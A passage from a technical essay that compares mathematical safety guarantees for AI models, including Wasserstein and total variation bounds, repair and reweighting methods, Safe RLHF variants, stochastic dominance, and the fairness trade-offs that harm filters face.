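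probability of harm ≤ W₁/r.

This is Markov's inequality. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) uses it in a similar way to relate the earthmover distance to the Prokhorov metric, another distance between distributions. If the reference itself has a harm rate h and its harmless outputs are at least r away from the harmful region, the bound becomes h + W₁/r.

If every reference response scores 1, then r = 4, and a model at an earthmover distance of 0.02 has a harm rate of at most 0.5%. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, study planning problems in which a random quantity must stay inside a safe set with high probability, for every distribution within a given earthmover distance of the data. They give the exact worst case, a result they take from earlier work. The worst distribution comes from moving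 data points just across the boundary of the unsafe set, closest first, until the allowed distance is used up. If all the points are equally far away, this gives exactly W₁/r, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

Their result also shows that a small share of borderline outputs can greatly raise the worst-case harm rate. Suppose 90% of the reference responses still score 1, but 10% score 4.9. Moving the borderline responses to 5 uses 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the allowed 0.02. The remaining 0.01 can move another 0.25% of responses from 1 to 5. The worst-case harm rate is now 10.25%, about twenty times as high as before, although the reference is still entirely harmless and the model is no further from it.

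Total variation needs no such margin. It is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, so a model within 0.01 of a harmless reference has a harm rate of at most 1%. This holds for any definition of harm under which the reference is harmless, including one chosen after deployment. On a bounded scale, closeness in total variation also implies closeness in earthmover distance, since W₁ is at most the total variation distance times the largest distance between two points.

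The reverse fails even for smooth distributions. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of the density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1, which approaches the uniform distribution in earthmover distance (W₁) as n grows, but not in total variation. A short calculation gives a W₁ of 1/(2πn), which is about 0.0016 for n = 100, while the total variation distance is 1/π, or about 0.32, for any n. If the harmful outputs were those where the density is above 1, their probability would be 82%, compared with 50% under the uniform distribution, even though the two distributions differ by only a small average distance moved.

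Text is partly protected against this because it is discrete. Gibbs and Su show that if any two different outputs in a finite set are at least d_min apart, the total variation distance is at most W₁ divided by d_min. If we measure the distance between two responses by the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, d_min is 1. A model whose responses differ from the reference's by 0.01 tokens on average can then be harmful at most one percentage point more often. If the average difference is a whole token, the bound is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. This is appropriate, because changing one token can turn "take two tablets" into "take twenty tablets".

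These bounds help explain why researchers still repair data with the Wasserstein distance. Del Barrio and colleagues call total variation the natural distance for fairness but say it is difficult to compute. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it also gives no direction in which to move the data. But a safety guarantee based on the Wasserstein distance requires establishing the margin r separately.

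### Repairing one dangerous prompt

Suppose a model always answers a prompt harmfully, with a score of 10, and a safe reference always scores 0. Geometric repair with λ = 0.4 would produce answers that score 6. This would reduce the distance to the reference by 40%, but the harm rate would still be 100%. With λ above 0.5, the score would drop below 5 and the harm rate would fall from 100% to zero.

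In theory, geometric repair with a large λ protects this prompt completely, but nobody can average two pieces of text. A response halfway between instructions for making a poison and a refusal might contain half of the instructions, and the harm would depend on which half. A developer could instead average the model's internal representations, as *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* does for bias, but then a given λ no longer corresponds to a known harm score.

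*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) uses optimal transport in this way to make text less toxic, with an adjustable strength λ. It worked best at λ = 1, where it reduced toxicity by a factor of up to 7.5 on the small open-weight model Gemma2-2B. A competing steering method was very sensitive to λ and to which layer it modified. These results are measured averages, and how far the representations moved does not by itself limit how toxic an output can be.

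Random repair is easy to apply to a language model. A router sends each request to the reference model with probability λ and to the original model otherwise. For any prompt, the probability of a harmful response becomes λ times the reference model's probability plus 1 − λ times the original model's. If the reference model is harmless on every prompt, this probability is at most 1 − λ, however dangerous the original model is. Random repair therefore bounds the probability of harm on each prompt without requiring a margin or a harm score for intermediate responses.

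But the guarantee is weak. With λ = 0.95, the dangerous prompt still gets a harmful answer 5% of the time. Someone who sends it 20 times, with an independent coin toss each time, gets at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reducing this to 1% would require a λ of about 0.9995, and the original model would then hardly be used.

The developer could also toss the coin once for each prompt and remember the result. Repeating a prompt would then never help an attacker, although changing a word would get a new toss. About 5% of the prompts that the original model always answers harmfully would still always get harmful answers. The average harm rate is the same under both arrangements. The first resembles model U from earlier, and this one resembles model V.

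Random repair also replaces the original model as often on harmless prompts as on dangerous ones. If the original is more helpful than the reference, removing 95% of the harm also removes 95% of that advantage. A developer who can identify dangerous material in advance would do better to intervene only there. Two methods from 2026 try to do this, one by changing the training data and the other by changing the prompts.

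### Reweighting the data for fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the examples look harmless. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense called Safety Optimal Transport, which gives each training example a weight.

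The method first runs every example, consisting of a prompt and its response, through the original model and records the internal representation at the last token. The distance between two examples is the cosine distance between their representations, which depends on the angle between them. The method then chooses the weights to make the following difference as small as possible:

½ × (distance from the weighted data to a safe set) − ½ × (distance from the weighted data to a harmful set).

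Both distances are optimal transport distances. The first term pulls the data towards the safe set, and the second pushes it away from the harmful set. In the main experiments, the safe set had 50 trusted examples from the same task and the harmful set had 5,000 examples from a public collection. The researchers mixed 500 harmful examples into a training set of 5,000, kept the 4,000 with the highest weights, and fine-tuned the model on those, using the weights to set how much each example counted.

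They then gave each model 1,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The table shows the share of responses that another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged harmful. DSIR, the strongest competing method on these four tests, selects training examples whose word patterns resemble those of the safe set.

| Model and training task | Ordinary fine-tuning | DSIR | Safety Optimal Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
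| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 42.6% | 23.5% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 37.1% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, general instructions | 64.9% | 16.8% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 67.0% | 28.1% | 21.3% |

The improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is large, but for Qwen3-8B on general instructions the much simpler DSIR did equally well. Helpfulness on the task stayed about the same. Further tests on Llama-3.1-8B with general instructions indicate where the benefit comes from. Dropping a fifth of the examples without using the weights in training gave a harm rate of 20.5%, close to the full method's 19.7%. Using the weights without dropping any examples gave 37.7%. The pull alone gave 22.4%, while the push alone gave 44.1%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

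The choice of safe set matters even more. When the researchers replaced the 50 examples from the task with safe examples from a general collection, the harm rate rose to 54.3%, higher than with no defense. The safe examples evidently also had to resemble the harmless part of the training data, since otherwise the method may give examples low weights for being off topic rather than harmful.

Wang and colleagues present their method as an alternative to judging examples one at a time. It has no theorem about outputs, and the distances it optimizes could not easily supply one, because they are measured between sets of training examples. Nobody knows how to calculate from them what the model will output after training. Even a guarantee about the data alone would require a margin between safe and harmful examples as well as a small average distance, and the paper's own cases show that this margin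 can be thin. For example, one instruction asks the model to put a list of sexually explicit terms into lower case, which has the form of an ordinary text-editing task. The pull alone gave this example a high weight, while the combined method gave it a low one.

The evidence for the method is therefore experimental and consists of average harm rates, which cannot distinguish a model like U from one like V. The paper also acknowledges that the harmful set is fixed, so new kinds of attack may require new examples.

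### Rewriting prompts for image models

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, leave the model alone and change what reaches it. Their paper does contain theorems, and the first of them uses total variation in the opposite direction from the bounds above. The reference here is the original image model, which is unsafe on some prompts. For each prompt, let the unsafety be the average of a score between 0 and 1 over the images that the prompt produces. Two distributions can't differ in the average of such a score by more than their total variation distance. It follows that for any modified model and any prompt,

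unsafety of the modified model ≥ unsafety of the original − total variation distance between them.

If a prompt has an unsafety of 0.9 and a developer wants to reduce it to 0.05, the distribution of images for that prompt has to change by at least 0.85 in total variation. The theorem gives only the minimum change needed. A change of this size doesn't guarantee that the model will be safe, since a model could change completely and become worse.

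Averaging over prompts gives the same inequality for the whole prompt distribution. Lee and colleagues interpret it as a trade-off between safety and faithfulness to the prompt. They found that existing methods that produced fewer inappropriate images on unsafe prompts tended to depart further from the original model on benign ones. But the inequality allows a model to become safer without changing its outputs on benign prompts. A developer could make Model V completely harmless by changing only its outputs on the ten bad prompts. The total variation distance would be 1 for each of those and 0 for the other 990, so the average would be only 0.01.

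This is the reason for intervening only on dangerous prompts. A prompt is safe if its unsafety under the original model is at most a fixed tolerance τ. The ideal method leaves safe prompts unchanged and replaces any other prompt with the nearest safe one, measured by the angle between numerical representations of the two sentences. Lee and colleagues prove that the resulting unsafety is at most τ for every prompt. This follows because the original model now receives only safe prompts. The result bounds the average unsafety score for each prompt, which is a stronger guarantee than any small earthmover distance could give.

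Nobody can carry out the ideal method, because checking whether each prompt is safe would take many images. The practical version works in two stages. First, a language model proposes rewrites of the prompt and scores each for safety from its text alone, and a search picks one that is close to the original and apparently safe. The image model then produces one image from the rewritten prompt. A second model, which can read images, scores the result, and the system accepts the image if the score is at most τ. Otherwise it tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

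The theorem does not apply to this version. Each check covers a single image, and the paper states that it is "not a distributional guarantee over all draws". A prompt whose first image passes could produce an unsafe one the next time, although the system would check that one as well. More seriously, when every attempt fails, the algorithm returns the last image anyway. If it returned a blank image instead, every picture that reached a user would have passed the check. That would be a guarantee for each single output, though only as reliable as the model doing the checking.

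With τ = 0.05, the share of inappropriate images from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model on a benchmark of unsafe prompts fell from 51% to 4%. On two other collections of unsafe prompts, it fell from 36% to 6% and from 52% to 4%. Four kinds of adversarial rewording raised the rate on the first benchmark to at most 6%. The researchers counted inappropriate images with two detectors that are not part of the method, so these figures are not just the system's own assessment of its output.

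The method also left 97.7% of ordinary image captions unchanged. Two rival systems that block suspicious prompts produced no image for 14% and 33% of the same captions. Random repair strong enough to cut the rate from 51% to 4% would have needed to replace the original model on at least 92% of all requests, including harmless ones.

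## Average and whole-distribution limits in safety training

Developers more often make a model safer by training it than by rewriting prompts. They then have to decide how much harm to tolerate and whether to measure it for each response or over many. One line of research began in 2023 with a limit on the harm in every response, but its designers immediately replaced that with a limit on the average harm across responses. Later methods try to recover some of the protection lost.

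### From every response to the average

Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and researchers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. The researchers then adjust the language model so that its responses get high rewards. If a single reward covers both helpfulness and safety, annotators have to weigh one against the other, and they may choose a detailed answer to a dangerous question over a safer one.

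Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected the two judgments separately. Their annotators ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. From the harmlessness data the researchers trained a cost model, which gives a prompt x and a response y a harm score C(x, y). The score can be negative, and anything above zero counts as harmful. Their first statement of the goal was to make the average reward as high as possible, subject to

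C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y.

This is a promise of zero harm, at least on the training prompts and as far as the cost model can detect harm. Dai and colleagues gave it up because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee safety for every response a model might give. The method works from samples, and a batch of responses can provide an estimate of an average but no proof that the model will never produce something. They replaced the limit with

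average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0,

where the average covers both prompts and responses. The developer chooses the margin d, which is meant to control the probability of a harmful response.

Requiring the average cost to be at most −d limits the share of harmful responses, p, only if costs have a lower bound, and the limit weakens as that bound falls. Suppose no response costs less than −M. Harmless responses can then lower the average by at most (1 − p)M, and harmful ones only raise it, so p ≤ 1 − d/M. With M = 20 and d = 10, half of all responses could still be harmful.

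During training, the algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a penalty weight unrelated to the amount of repair. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the average is below it. Training then shifts back towards helpfulness, even if many individual responses are still unsafe.

The limit also depends on where the cost model puts zero. Comparing responses gives only the differences in their costs, so Dai and colleagues added a second training term, based on the safety labels, that pushes harmful responses above zero and safe ones below. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh this term. Five responses to one prompt provide ten comparisons but only five labels, and a safe response can end up above zero because the others were safer. In one example, a novelist asks how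 a character could pick a lock, and the response says that this takes a lockpick and recommends calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this response 0.80, which counts as unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model on labels alone, but they still limit the average cost. They write that making every sample safe would require a worst-case limit over all responses, which they expect would make training brittle. Some methods that don't change the model's weights also limit the average. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate a suitable λ from a small set of prompts, then sample several responses and pick the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. Other decoding methods aim to make each response safe.

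### Safe responses that offset unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls a model "expected safe" if its average cost is at most zero and "critically safe" if no response has a cost above zero. Every critically safe model is expected safe, but the reverse is false. To illustrate what it calls "safety compensation", the paper gives the example of a model that answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model is expected safe, but it is not critically safe because the second response is unsafe.

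Their method, RePO, replaces the average cost with the average of max(C(x, y), 0), which counts only violations. In the example this is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, and making the first response safer would not reduce it. Pandit and colleagues also penalize only violations, but they take the maximum after averaging, so the penalty in the example is max(−2.5, 0) = 0.

In each training step, RePO splits a batch of responses into safe and unsafe ones. It uses the safe responses only to make the model more helpful, and the unsafe ones to train it to balance helpfulness against safety. The penalty weight λ grows with the average violation and never shrinks.

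Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to the original limit on every response if λ can grow without bound, because any positive average violation then leads to an infinite penalty. But a language model normally gives every token, and therefore every possible text, some probability. If any of those texts is harmful, every such model has a positive average violation and fails the original limit, unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens. In practice, the algorithm caps λ, so it accepts some violations in exchange for more helpfulness or for smaller violations elsewhere.

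RePO therefore defines safety for each response but still minimizes an average. An average violation of 0.05 could come from one response in 100 with a cost of 5 or from one in 20 with a cost of 1. If every harmful response has a cost of 5, models U and V also both have an average violation of 0.05, even though U's 1% harm rate is spread over all prompts and V's is concentrated in ten of 1,000.

The experiments show that counting only violations helps. One started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. The researchers also compared finished models. SACPO, in the table, is another method based on average safety that trains directly on people's comparisons.

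| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
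| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

After Safe RLHF, Llama-3.2-3B had an average cost well below zero, yet the cost model rated almost a quarter of its responses unsafe. The safe responses must have averaged about −9 or lower to offset them. RePO raised the share of safe responses from 76.74% to 91.46%, but it also lowered the average cost by another 5.5 points, so Safe RLHF with a larger margin might have achieved some of the same gain. Alpaca-7B provides better evidence that safe responses can offset unsafe ones in the average, because the two methods reached similar averages, but 9.4% of responses were unsafe with Safe RLHF and 3.9% with RePO.

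GPT-4 judged far fewer responses safe than the cost model did, partly because it rated mostly different prompts. Its judgments are still a useful check, since the cost model had also guided the training. For Alpaca-7B, the cost model favors Safe RLHF over SACPO, but GPT-4 favors SACPO.

### A confidence level for the average

A limit on average cost applies to all prompts that users might send, but training uses only a sample of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside for the test and trains a candidate model on the rest. Training uses a pessimistic limit, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the candidate is more likely to pass the test.

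The candidate then answers the prompts set aside, and the method uses Student's t-test to compute an upper confidence limit for its average cost. If the limit is low enough, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the model from before training. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method does not return a model whose true average cost is too high.

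This is the average bound with confidence from the table of five promises. Setting δ = 0.1 gives 90% confidence in a limit on the average cost. It does not mean that 90% of responses are safe. Suppose a candidate's costs on 4,000 held-out prompts have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The upper limit on its average cost is about −0.3, so it passes a test with a threshold of zero. If its costs follow a bell curve, about 48% of its responses have costs above zero and are therefore harmful.

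The 90% confidence level also does not mean that 90% of the models that pass are safe. It applies to the whole procedure, which counts "No Solution Found" as a safe result. If a developer's candidates are always unsafe, the test passes at most 10% of them, as the theorem states, but every model that passes is unsafe.

The theorem assumes that the average of the held-out costs is normally distributed. This is a reasonable approximation for large samples unless very rare, very high costs make up much of the average. The theorem also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

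Another difficulty is that people's safety labels don't determine the zero point of HC-RLHF's cost model. HC-RLHF drops the term that Safe RLHF used to fix this point and learns costs from comparisons alone. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 20 to the cost of every response to one prompt would fit the data equally well. Zero could therefore lie in a different place for each prompt, and an average over prompts may be below zero for reasons unrelated to harm.

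To test the guarantee, the researchers ran the procedure 30 times on a small model with δ = 0.1, and none of the runs returned a model whose average cost was too high. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur about 4% of the time. In a single comparison at five thresholds, from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. With GPT-4 judging harmlessness on 100 prompts, HC-RLHF's response won on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

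### Comparing whole distributions of cost

An average can stay low while a few responses become much worse. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) try to control the entire distribution of costs with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). They compare the new model with a reference, usually the model before safety training.

Let Q_new(q) and Q_ref(q) be the costs at rank q in each distribution. RAD aims for

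Q_new(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1.

The reference's costs then have first-order stochastic dominance over the new model's costs, meaning that for every cost threshold, the new model is no more likely than the reference to exceed it. Dominance here means being larger, so the safer model is the one whose costs are dominated. This is a strong distribution-level guarantee because the new model's harm rate is no higher than the reference's wherever one sets the threshold for harm.

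Many pairs of distributions cross, with one lower at some ranks and higher at others. RAD therefore measures the total improvement,

G = ∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq,

and requires G to be at least some number κ. Optimal transport gives the same quantity. Over all couplings of the two distributions, G is the smallest possible average of max(reference cost − new cost, 0), and pairing the costs by rank achieves it. This formulation is useful because a slightly smoothed version of the transport problem has gradients that a training algorithm can follow.

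Requiring a large G is not the same as requiring dominance. The paper itself cautions that the objective "does not by itself certify" dominance. The missing part is the total worsening,

H = ∫₀¹ max(Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q), 0) dq,

which is zero exactly when dominance holds. Suppose the reference has a cost of 0 on every response, while the new model has −20 on 90% of its responses and 200 on the other 10%. Then G = 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies the value κ = 10 from the experiments. But H = 0.1 × 200 = 20, the harm rate has risen from zero to 10%, and even the average cost has risen by 2.

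The fall in average cost always equals G − H, an identity that the paper proves in a more general form. Since H is never negative, any model that lowers the average cost by κ also has a G of at least κ. Taken literally, RAD's basic requirement is therefore weaker than a matching limit on the average, although it is meant to be stronger. Requiring H to be zero would enforce dominance. Chittepu and colleagues report that H typically approached zero towards the end of their training runs, but this is not guaranteed.

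Developers who worry mainly about the worst responses can give high ranks more weight. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the costs at all ranks,

ρ = ∫₀¹ w(q) Q(q) dq,

where the weights w(q) are never negative, never decrease as q rises, and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Putting all the weight equally on the top tenth gives the average cost of the worst 10% of responses, known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For costs of 0, 5 and 10, each with probability one third, the average is 5, the CVaR of the worst third is 10, and the linear weights w(q) = 2q give about 7.2.

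If dominance holds, every spectral risk measure is no worse under the new model than under the reference. RAD can also put the weights inside G, in which case the reduction in the corresponding risk measure is the weighted G minus the weighted H, so the same caveat applies.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with seven weightings. They used the cost model to measure the share of safe responses, which was 55% before safety training. They also used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each RAD model or the Safe RLHF model gave the less harmful response to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, which was not used in training. The figures are averages over three training runs.

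| Training | Safe responses | HarmBench: RAD better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, one high rank (value at risk) | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
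| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, as one might expect if its requirement is no stricter. Value at risk, which depends on a single rank and is not a spectral measure, produced a smaller share of safe responses. Results for these two weightings also varied a lot between runs. The other five weightings produced somewhat more safe responses than Safe RLHF, and four of them also did better on HarmBench. The CVaR model had the largest share of safe responses but a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF model, so its costs were not lower at every rank. It also scored lower on helpfulness.

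### Dominance and the individual prompt

Even true dominance provides a guarantee only about the distribution of harm scores, not the score on any single prompt. Suppose a model answers three equally common prompts, and each answer gets a harm score from 0 to 10, where 5 or more counts as harmful. Training changes the scores as follows.

| Prompt | Cost before training | Cost after training |
|---|---|---|
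| A | 0 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 4 |

Sorted from lowest to highest, the costs were 0, 5 and 10 before training and are 0, 4 and 9 afterwards. The cost at each rank is no higher than before, so dominance holds and H is zero. The average falls from 5 to 4.33, the worst cost from 10 to 9 and the harm rate from two thirds to one third. But the person who sends prompt A used to get a harmless answer and now gets a seriously harmful one.

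RAD cannot detect this change because its limit is law-invariant, a term that *Monetary Risk Measures* (2020) uses for measures of financial risk. Exchanging the costs of two equally common prompts leaves a law-invariant measure unchanged. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) notes that every spectral risk measure has this property. The average cost that Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF limit and the average violation that RePO minimizes also have it. The property is reasonable for a bank, which bears all the losses in its portfolio and can offset one against another. The users of a language model do not share their losses, so a safer answer for B and C does not help A.

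Economists have the same problem when they measure who benefits from growth. The usual method compares incomes at each rank of the distribution before and after growth, though different people may occupy that rank. In *Non-anonymous growth incidence curves, Income mobility and social welfare dominance*, Bourguignon objects that this ignores each person's starting income, and argues that social welfare should depend on both initial and final incomes.

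Strassen's theorem states exactly what dominance guarantees to individuals. The new distribution of costs dominates the reference distribution if and only if some coupling pairs each new cost with a reference cost at least as large. (*Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019) points out that Strassen's own paper mentions this only briefly, as one application of a more general theorem.) Given such a coupling, whenever a new cost exceeds a threshold its partner does too, so the new model cannot exceed the threshold more often than the reference model. For the other direction, *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) pairs costs by rank. Dominance means that the new cost at each rank is no higher than the reference cost, so no pair contains an increase.

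In the example, this coupling pairs A's old cost of 0 with B's new cost of 0, B's old 5 with C's new 4, and C's old 10 with A's new 9. The cost doesn't increase in any pair, but every pair compares two different prompts. If we pair each prompt with itself, A's cost rises by 9. Dominance guarantees only that some pairing without increases exists.

Total and geometric repair avoid this gap because they carry out the pairing by moving each person's own score. Safety training uses the coupling only to calculate the distance between two distributions. RAD's adjustment for a sampled response depends on that response's cost and the ranks of the pooled costs, not on the previous cost for the same prompt.

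Dominance also places almost no limit on how many prompts get worse. The cost of half the prompts could rise from 0 to 10 if the cost of the other half fell from 10 to 0. With 1,000 prompts whose costs are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 10, training could raise 999 of the costs by 0.01 and lower the highest from 10 to 0.01 without changing the distribution.

Strassen's theorem can apply even when harms are not all ranked on a single scale. *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem for Eventual Domination* (2025) states it for partial orders, in which some outcomes are neither better nor worse than others. A developer could record privacy harm and medical harm separately and call one response worse than another only if it is at least as bad in both respects, without deciding how many leaked addresses are as bad as one dangerous dose. Dominance would then require that the new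 model be no more likely than the old one to produce an outcome in any set that includes everything worse than its members. But the guarantee would still concern only some pairing of the models' responses, and paired responses could come from different prompts.

Dominance would protect each prompt only if it held separately for the responses to that prompt. The probability of harm q(x) would then be no higher than under the reference for any prompt x. This would require enough responses to each prompt to estimate a distribution, but RAD's training used two per prompt and pooled them across prompts.

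### Limits that compare each prompt with itself

One intermediate method averages the worst responses to each prompt, then averages those results over all prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse form of RLHF that does this with rewards. Applied to harm, the method can give U and V different scores. Suppose a harmful response counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, and we average the worst tenth of responses. If we pool all the prompts, this average is 10% for both models. If we take the worst tenth for each prompt separately, the average is 10% on every prompt under U. Under V it is 100% on ten prompts and zero on the other 990, which averages 1%. The method therefore favors V, the model that concentrates its harm, and it can still accept more harm on one prompt in exchange for less on another.

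Medical statistics has a more direct measure, the "fraction negatively affected", which is the probability that a treatment leaves a person worse off than the alternative would have. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) gives the example of chemotherapy that improves average survival but exposes some patients to severe toxicity. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a treatment with zero average effect can still harm a sizable group, and that even an experiment can't reveal the group's size. Each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody observes what the other would have done. If half of patients recover under a new treatment and half under the old one, the share who would recover only under the old one could be anything from zero to 50%.

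Developers of language models are in a better position because they can give the same prompt to the old and new models as often as they like, and so estimate the change in q(x) for each tested prompt. A limit on the share of prompts that get worse still has to ignore small changes to be useful. Replacing V with U makes 990 of the 1,000 prompts worse, each by one percentage point, while replacing U with V makes only ten worse, each by 99 points.

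Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a limit of this kind for fine-tuning. For a set of prompts paired with safe responses, they measure how much fine-tuning lowers the probability of each response, relative to the reference model. This drop may exceed a threshold τ for at most a share α of the examples. In the main experiments, at most 5% of safe responses may lose more than about 10% of their original probability. Under such a limit on the costs in the three-prompt example, A would count as a violation, however much B and C had improved.

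They also prove that a limit on the average can't replace this one. If damage is never negative and averages at most μ, the share of examples with damage greater than τ can still take any value below μ/τ. If improvements can offset damage, as in safety compensation, the share is no longer limited to μ/τ.

A small change to the model usually leaves the number of violations unchanged, so the algorithm cannot use that count to work out how to improve. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore use a smoother quantity that is always at least as large as the share of violations. At each step, they change the ordinary training update only as much as necessary to keep this quantity within the limit. The mathematical guarantee assumes they know the quantity exactly, but in practice they estimate it from small batches.

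The limit also allows 5% of the examples to get worse by any amount, and those examples could all concern the same topic. Because the limit compares the model with an earlier version, it can preserve a bad starting point. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B where half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses on separate test prompts from 78.6% to about 90%, while the new method kept it between 77.6% and 79.4%.

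## What can be guaranteed for every individual and for many groups

A limit on the share of prompts on which a model gets worse protects no particular user or group. A developer might prefer to promise something to every user, or at least to every group. Some of these promises contradict each other, however good the model is. Others are consistent, but no finite sample can show that they hold.

### Error rates that cannot all be equal

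The contradictions emerged in the dispute over COMPAS's risk scores for defendants. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that several fairness criteria for such scores can't all hold when reoffending is more common in one group than in another. This conflict follows from arithmetic and applies equally to a filter that flags harmful prompts.

Let p be the share of prompts that are harmful. Let m be the filter's miss rate, the share of harmful prompts it lets through, and let v be its precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful. The filter correctly flags a share p(1 − m) of all prompts. These make up a fraction v of everything it flags, so it wrongly flags a share p(1 − m)(1 − v)/v of all prompts. Dividing by the share of harmless prompts, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's identity:

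false-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same precision (say 0.8) and the same miss rate (say 0.2) but different values of p, their false-flag rates must differ.

| Per 1,000 prompts | 10% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 100 | 500 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 80 | 400 |
| All prompts flagged | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

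Someone in the second group with a harmless prompt is nine times as likely to be blocked. The developer could equalize the false-flag rates, but then the precision or the miss rate would have to differ between the groups.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel theorem for scores that are probabilities. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% turn out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same is true of people who turn out negative.

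A short calculation shows why. Suppose that in both groups, positive cases have an average score of y and negative cases an average score of x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. This can hold for two different values of p only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. If a calibrated harm filter gives harmful prompts an average score of 0.8, harmless prompts average 0.022 when 10% of prompts are harmful and 0.2 when half are, as in the table. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

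These results rule out certain equalities between groups. A safety promise usually sets a limit instead, and several limits can hold at once. The filter in the table has a miss rate of at most 20%, a precision of at least 80% and a false-flag rate of at most 20% in both groups. The identity still makes some limits hard to meet. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the same precision and miss rate require a false-flag rate of 0.02%.

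### Conformal prediction

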